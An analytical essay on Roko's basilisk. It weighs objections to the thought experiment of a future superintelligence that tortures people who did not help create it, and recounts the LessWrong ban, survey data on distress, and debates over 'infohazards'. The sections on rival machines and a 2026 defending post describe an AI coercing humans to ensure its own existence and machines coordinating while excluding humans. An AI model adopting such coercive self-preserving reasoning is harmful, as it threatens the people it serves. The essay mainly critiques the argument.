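The fifth premise has separate problems. RationalWiki points out that an accurate simulation of someone long dead would require data that no longer exist, and that people who don't regard a copy as themselves have little to fear from its suffering. These objections don't apply to anyone still alive when the machine arrives, since it could punish that person directly.

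A benevolent machine might also refuse to blackmail anyone. Yudkowsky put the probability that such a machine would torture people for not helping at about zero, and said that if he expected a design to do that, he would build a different one. A machine that only counted lives saved might still make the threat, because so many people die each day its creation is delayed. But Roko's argument was aimed at a design meant to follow human values, and most humans are horrified by torture. This seems a strong objection to Roko's version, though it doesn't apply to a machine that doesn't care about people.

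### Rival machines and Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers even if they doubt God exists, because the possible reward is infinite and they give up little by doing so. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that many religions promise bliss to their own followers and punishment to everyone else, and describes an imagined "God of Atheism" who has hidden himself on purpose.

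The same reply works against the basilisk. In the original discussion, Yudkowsky pointed out that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI. If machine A punishes people who didn't help it, machine B might punish people who helped A. Without a reason to think A more likely than B, a person who gives in to A risks an equally imaginary punishment from B.

Large stakes don't make the argument work. When a commenter put the machine's probability below one in a billion, Roko answered that 10<sup>50</sup> lives were at stake, which could outweigh such a small probability. But the stakes are just as large for the rival machine, so they multiply both sides of the comparison. In 2020 Roko compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and accepted that the "many gods" reply defeats it.

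*Is acausal extortion possible?*, a LessWrong question about an alien extortionist, tries another way around the improbability. It argues that if the many-worlds interpretation is correct, the extortionist is certain to exist in some branch. By the same reasoning, aliens who punish people for giving in are also certain to exist in some branch.

### A version without the benevolent machine

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post of 26 April 2026 that readers voted down to a score of −8, defends a version with fewer assumptions. Its machine has no interest in saving lives. It only wants to exist, and it punishes people who didn't make its existence more likely. The post replies to most of the objections above:

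- **Cost:** the machine could carry out the punishment in only a small, random selection of possible worlds.
- **Rivals:** machines that are good at acausal bargaining could coordinate instead of making contradictory threats.
- **Pascal's wager:** an AI built on this planet within a few decades is far more plausible than an arbitrary god, and it would probably want to exist.
- **Modelling:** a human needs to understand only the simple piece of reasoning that leads to the threat, and can ignore the rest of the machine's mind.

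The reply about the resources punishment requires resembles what the economist Thomas Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. Bostrom gives the example of a nuclear power that threatens to raise the risk of war, which is less dangerous for it and more believable than threatening to start one. Punishing rarely would also reduce the resources the basilisk's policy requires, but bluffing would require even fewer.

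The reply about Pascal has some force, since a future AI is a more realistic prospect than a god invented for the sake of argument. Yet knowing that an AI would want to exist doesn't tell anyone which AI to help, and someone who speeds up AI research in general might be helping a rival. If the machines can coordinate, they could just as well agree to make no threats. The post treats this as a serious possibility but warns that the machines might leave humans out of the agreement, much as humans leave out the animals they eat.

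The modelling reply is the most important because it would answer the objection about bluffing, but it fails. A human may well understand an argument that a superintelligence will consider, but that doesn't show whether the superintelligence will act on it. The post cites the many people who remain disturbed by the basilisk as evidence, but their distress is useful to the machine only if it leads them to help, and *p* counts only the people who do.

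The post ends by arguing that since no single objection is decisive, a rational person who is already deeply worried would try to speed up AI progress, even at a probability of 0.1 percent. This repeats Pascal's reasoning and leaves out the rival machines.

### Commitment hazard or ideological hazard

Bostrom defines a commitment hazard as a risk that learning something will weaken "one's ability credibly to commit to some course of action". His first example is blackmail, which cannot begin until the target learns of the threat. The second is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can't reliably swerve at the last moment, so a rational opponent gives way.

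The blackmail example did not come from Roko, since it appears in the Bostrom draft that a web archive saved on 22 December 2009, seven months before Roko's post. Bostrom was not classifying the basilisk, so what follows is an interpretation of his categories.

If Roko's argument is sound, it is a commitment hazard. A person who has never thought of the machine is like the blindfolded driver, because no threat can influence them. Once they learn the argument, the threat can influence them, and they can still refuse to give in but must do so deliberately.

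The argument seems very likely to be unsound, but it can still upset people, and several LessWrong users have reported that it upset them. If it is unsound, it most closely matches what Bostrom calls an ideological hazard, in which information leads someone in a bad direction by combining with false beliefs or incomplete knowledge. He imagines Bob, who believes that a certain scripture is literally true and does whatever it commands. The scripture contains a command to drink sea water, which Bob hasn't read yet. If someone tells him about it, he will drink sea water and suffer for it.

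For a reader who already accepts most of Roko's premises, the post works like the missing page. The comparison fits best when the reader acts on the post, for instance by giving away money they need or, as a footnote in the 2026 post suggests, resigning from a job in AI safety. Distress alone fits better under Bostrom's category of psychological reaction hazard.

The two classifications imply opposite responses. A commitment hazard gets worse as more people understand the threat, which is a reason to keep quiet about it. The harm from an ideological hazard depends on a mistake, and correcting that mistake requires discussing the argument openly.

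## The LessWrong ban and the case against calling ideas hazardous

Yudkowsky publicly tried to stop people from learning Roko's argument. Soon after Roko posted it in July 2010, Yudkowsky left a furious comment, partly in capital letters. He called Roko an idiot and wrote that a superintelligence has a motive to carry out blackmail only if its targets think about the blackmail in enough detail. He said he was banning the post to spare readers nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences that motive. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject from LessWrong.

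One user retaliated with a threat of his own. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* (karma is the site's score for votes received), waitingforgodel wrote that he had vowed seven weeks earlier to raise existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction, by 0.0001 percent each time a moderator censored something. He planned to send emails supporting a law that he thought conservatives would like and that would make a dangerous AI more likely. Yudkowsky deleted a post, and 20 minutes later waitingforgodel reported that he had carried out the threat. A commenter multiplied the figure by the world's population and got about 6,790 expected deaths, though nobody can measure the effect of an email that finely. The threat resembled the basilisk's, since it could work only on someone who cared about the outcome. Yudkowsky responded by ignoring it.

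LessWrong later adopted a written deletion policy with a clause on information hazards. Users noticed that the clause excluded harm to mental health, which was the only harm anyone had reported from the basilisk. Another clause covered topics that moderators had asked people to stop discussing, so moderators could keep the ban without claiming that the idea was dangerous. In the thread *Meta deletion policy*, one user suspected that administrators overestimate what their rules achieve, much as managers credit daily stand-up meetings when a project finishes on time.

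By then the story had spread beyond the forum. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor at RationalWiki wrote that LessWrong's leaders were hiding a terrible idea and added, "Yes they really do believe that." In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and David Auerbach wrote about it in Slate under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In October 2015 Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor, announced in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that the ban was no longer in effect, though moderators could still delete low-quality discussions.

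### What Yudkowsky and other users believed

Yudkowsky later said on Reddit that it had never occurred to him that Roko's benevolent machine would really torture people. He said he had shouted because Roko seemed to believe the idea would get its readers tortured and had posted it on the public internet anyway. He worried that one of the many similar arguments someone might construct might survive the obvious objections, and he thought none of them could do a reader any good. He compared publishing such an argument to painting the lethal image from "BLIT" on a wall.

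The 2010 comment mostly fits this account. Yudkowsky doubts in it that anyone foolish enough to think hard about such blackmailers knows enough to be in danger, and he doesn't endorse Roko's prediction. But he doesn't reject it either, and he says Roko may have given superintelligences a stronger motive to do evil. A reader in 2010 could reasonably have concluded he thought the danger was real. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he should have made his position clear.

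So it is fair to say he took this family of arguments seriously. There is much less evidence for the more common claim that LessWrong users believed Roko. According to Bensinger, other commenters promptly rejected the argument, and the articles saying otherwise don't establish how many users accepted it. He also found no example of anyone using the argument to raise money, although RationalWiki described it as an argument for donating.

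The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) reports on a survey of 3,083 people in and around the community. Of those who answered the question about the basilisk argument, 5.1 percent called it correct, 71.8 percent said it was not, and 23.1 percent thought it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons. Even the 5.1 percent may be too high, because surveys always attract some joke answers and 8 of the 75 people in this group said they didn't know what the basilisk was. The group had given $6,601 to Yudkowsky's institute, about 5 percent of all the donations respondents reported, which is roughly its share of the sample.

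### How many people it upset

In the original discussion, Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute had been worried "to the point of having terrible nightmares". The story grew as others retold it:

- The *Observer* passed on a rumour that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown.
- Slate reported that, according to Yudkowsky, the post had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown.
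- Wikipedia at one time attributed a claim of nervous breakdowns to Yudkowsky, citing three sources that didn't contain it.
- IFLScience, in a 2025 article, put Roko's sentence about the nightmares in Yudkowsky's mouth, probably because Yudkowsky had quoted it before replying.

Some people were distressed. Roko came to regret encountering these ideas, and put the chance of harm at about 1 in 500. Commenting on waitingforgodel's post, one reader said the basilisk was the only thing she knew that she wished she didn't. Others had read it and felt nothing, or thought it was silly.

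The survey gives a better idea of how many people worried about the basilisk. About 9 percent of respondents had felt some anxiety about it, and another 12 percent had also felt anxious but said they worried about everything. The survey also asked respondents for the longest time they had spent worrying about it.

| Longest period of worry | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
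| A few seconds to an hour | 711 | 46.8% |
| A day to a week | 80 | 5.3% |
| A month or longer | 13 | 0.9% |

Of the 804 survey respondents who worried, 88 percent stopped within an hour. The figure is 93.8 percent according to the survey's write-up, but that includes everyone who never worried. It is also hard to reconcile the 804 who reported worrying with the 331 who said they had ever felt anxious. Many of the others may have counted time spent thinking about the problem.

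The respondents were volunteers answering six years after the event, and anyone the argument hurt badly may have left the community by then. Still, from these figures, the basilisk seems to have troubled a fair number of people briefly and a few for much longer. Respondents with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were much more likely to have been anxious about it.

### Why the ban backfired

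Suppressing an idea can create an attention hazard, because it shows people where to look. Bostrom warns that "clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire", because an adversary who notices someone trying to hide a secret may infer that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

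Yudkowsky defended the deletion by saying that the argument offered readers no benefit, so it didn't matter how likely it was to be true. Suppose the argument harms each reader with probability *p*, and *N* people would read it without a ban. The expected number of people harmed is *pN*, and since reading it has no benefit, any cut in readership is an improvement. But if a ban multiplies the readership by *k*, the expected number becomes *kpN*. Whenever *k* is greater than 1, the ban does more harm than good, whatever the value of *p*. The case for the ban therefore depends on whether it put off more readers than it attracted, regardless of the argument's merits.

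The ban probably increased the number of people who learned of the argument. In the 2016 survey, 323 people said they had read it in Roko's post and 314 had found it on RationalWiki. About four in five of those who knew the argument had learned it somewhere other than the post. Nobody knows how many would have come across the post if Yudkowsky had left it alone, so *k* can't be calculated, but it is hard to believe that Slate would have covered a forum post that most commenters had rejected if it hadn't been deleted. The ban also stopped LessWrong users from correcting what outsiders wrote, which left RationalWiki as the main source on the affair for years.

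Censorship sometimes works. A commenter replying to Bensinger pointed out that nobody hears about it when it does, so the famous failures may be a small minority. The commenter described a bot on Reddit's technology forum that removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Quiet moderation might have worked on the basilisk too, at least in the first few minutes, before many people had read the post. A private message might have been enough, since Roko described being persuaded that spreading the idea was wrong and mentioned an email conversation in which he and Yudkowsky had reasoned it through. Instead, Yudkowsky told everyone present that the thought was dangerous and then removed the material they needed to check his claim.

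Bensinger thinks the ban was wrong whether or not a repaired version of the argument seemed plausible. If one did, Yudkowsky shouldn't have made an example of Roko in a public thread. If none did, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards.

The basilisk has since become famous for being banned. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes how Musk looked up a pun on "Rococo" and found that the musician Grimes had already used it for a character in a 2015 video. The 2020 blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* describes the basilisk as basically a meme for mocking LessWrong. IFLScience's 2025 headline called it a "banned" thought experiment that readers might regret reading about, but the article says worrying about it is a little silly.

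Critics also use the basilisk against arguments about AI risk. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) quotes Carl Brown, who brings it up to discredit *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, and repeats Slate's line about breakdowns. Brown admits that some people in the AI risk community reject every version of the basilisk, but thinks the story shows what powers the community imagines a superintelligence would have. A bad argument posted on Yudkowsky's forum in 2010 doesn't help to answer whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

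### A label for the text or for the reader

The survey suggests that the danger of a cognitohazard depends at least as much on the reader as on the text, though the label makes it sound like a property of the text. One LessWrong user compared the basilisk to a pathogen that makes people ill only if it has the key to their locks, and thought that someone would have to talk themselves into caring about it.

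Warning labels can still be useful for dangers that depend on the person. Peanuts are harmless to most people, but a warning on the packet is useful because it names the ingredient and people with the allergy usually know they have it. A reader can't tell from the word "infohazard" alone what the danger is or whether they are vulnerable to it. They could tell both from a warning such as "this may distress people with obsessive fears about punishment".

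The word "infohazard" is also used far too broadly. People apply it to pathogen sequences and to spoilers, and the AI company Conjecture has an internal "infohazard policy" for information likely to speed up AI development. In *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info*, Yudkowsky gives the DNA sequence of smallpox as an example of what the word should not cover, since it does its reader no harm. The discussion under *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards* concerns claims that would be hazardous if true but are probably false. Suggested names for them included "conditional infohazard" and "Schrodinger's infohazard". Roko's argument belongs in that group, going by Yudkowsky's later description of his fears about it.

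Bostrom defined information hazards broadly to help people notice risks they would otherwise overlook. That breadth suits a catalogue, but it causes problems when someone uses the term to justify keeping a secret. A LessWrong commenter worried that the term sounds like "information we should all want suppressed" but technically includes information that only the speaker wants suppressed. Even if the worst likely result of reading a post is a bad night's sleep, a moderator who deletes it as an "infohazard" makes it sound more serious by associating it with dangers like smallpox.

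### Claims that nobody may check

Somebody has to examine an idea to find out whether it is dangerous. Yudkowsky has written that experts should never discuss real infohazards, even to explain why one fails, in case someone finds a way to repair it. If people followed that rule strictly, false alarms would go uncorrected indefinitely.

One LessWrong user who had decided not to read the basilisk tried to estimate its danger from other people's reactions. Three people he considered good reasoners had read it and thought it dangerous, and one had read it and was unconcerned, so he raised his estimate, which was sensible given what he knew. But another user pointed out that the alarmed readers had talked to each other, so their opinions were not independent. If he had read the argument, he could have looked for the flaw himself.

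A standard result in decision theory also puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that knowledge harms the knower. Suppose an agent must choose an action *a* and could first learn a fact *o* at no cost. Writing *U* for how well things turn out,

Σ<sub>*o*</sub> P(*o*) · max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*U* | *a*, *o*] ≥ max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*U* | *a*].

The left side is what the agent can expect if it learns the fact before choosing, and the right side is what it can expect if it doesn't. Learning can't lower the expectation, because the agent can ignore a useless fact and do what it would have done anyway. The result fails for people who can't ignore what they know, such as someone who has heard the end of a film, and for anyone whose knowledge changes how others treat them, such as a target of blackmail. These exceptions cover most of the examples in Bostrom's list. But a person who says "you are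 better off not knowing" ought to be able to say which exception applies, because people also withhold information for their own benefit.

The best answer to this objection is that checking can be done privately. A few trusted people could examine an argument without publishing it, as they can with a dangerous biological result. This works only if outsiders have some reason to trust the checkers, and it makes more sense for instructions for making a weapon, which can kill people who never read them, than for an argument that most readers found silly.

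Secrets also bring status. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that people inside a system of state secrecy gain rank through access to deeper secrets. If so, the people best placed to say that a secret is unnecessary have a personal reason not to. A secret that brings status may still be dangerous, since a real pathogen sequence would impress people too, but a hazard label is weak evidence of danger when it comes from someone who gains by applying it. One of Bensinger's commenters noted that much dangerous chemistry has no such glamour. It sits on "page 425 of volume 3" of a textbook, which nearly everyone who might misuse it would find too tedious to read.

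### Secrecy and distress around MIRI

A warning can also cause the fear it is meant to prevent. One reader in the 2010 discussion did not take the basilisk seriously when Roko posted it, but became distressed after learning of the censorship and concluding that other people must have had good reason to be alarmed. The reader blamed much of the distress on existing anxiety, depression and isolation. This is a single report, but it resembles the illness that spread after news coverage of the *Pokémon* broadcast.

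Jessica Taylor (2021) describes a more serious case in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. The Singularity Institute had by then become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor was a researcher from 2015 to 2017. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops for the same community. Taylor writes that MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, and that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, because discussing it might make AI arrive sooner. In October 2017 she had a psychotic episode, which also involved psychedelic drugs, and spent one to two weeks in hospital. She believed she had destroyed parts of the world with her mind. She asks whether this belief was surprising after a year of being encouraged to think a blog post could do the same.

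Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known blogger in the community, replied that Taylor had left out the main cause. He attributed most of the psychotic episodes she described to a separate social circle that was hostile to MIRI and encouraged psychedelics. Taylor answered in *Occupational Infohazards* that she had taken psychedelics before she was close to that circle, and that at least two other former MIRI employees with little connection to it had also become psychotic. Her former employer accepted in a reply that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. Taylor had argued that either her troubles were ordinary for professional work or MIRI was unusually harmful. Another critic objected that her troubles might have had causes outside work.

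Taylor's account is weak evidence that talk of infohazards causes psychosis, because one person's history, with no comparison group, can't separate the possible causes. Her complaint about accountability is stronger, because it doesn't depend on why she fell ill. She writes that the secrecy hid the information needed to judge whether it was necessary. She also says a member of a splinter group made her promise not to reveal the circumstances of a suicide because, the member said, they involved an infohazard. It took her years, she says, to see this as a cover-up. A critic found her wider claim of concealment in the community almost entirely unsubstantiated, with that case as the possible exception.

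### Warnings, consent and leaving ideas alone

Taylor put a content warning at the top of *Occupational Infohazards* and explains that people may reasonably want to avoid lines of thought that others followed into a crisis. This is consistent with her criticism of secrecy, because readers who see a warning know roughly what is coming and can decide whether to read on. A ban takes that choice away from everyone and often conceals the reason.

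Letting people choose whether to look did work for some. A newcomer to the 2010 discussion had worked out roughly why Yudkowsky had banned the topic, decided never to look, and resented anyone who made them more likely to come across it by accident. Another user was nervous about not knowing, looked, and wished they hadn't. A vague warning invites that mistake because it makes readers curious but gives them little information to decide with. It can easily end up advertising the idea, as IFLScience's headline shows.

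LessWrong's later moderators took a milder approach. They expected to remove a post for its content only in extremely rare cases, and thought they could address most of their concerns by making a post "unlisted", so that people given the link could still read and discuss it. That would have kept Roko's argument off the front page without making it secret.

Bostrom's advice is more modest than the way people use his term. He writes that in many cases "the best response is no response", and that sometimes the remedy is more information. For the basilisk, that could have meant leaving the post up and replying calmly that a machine gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Yudkowsky published that explanation four years after deleting the post.
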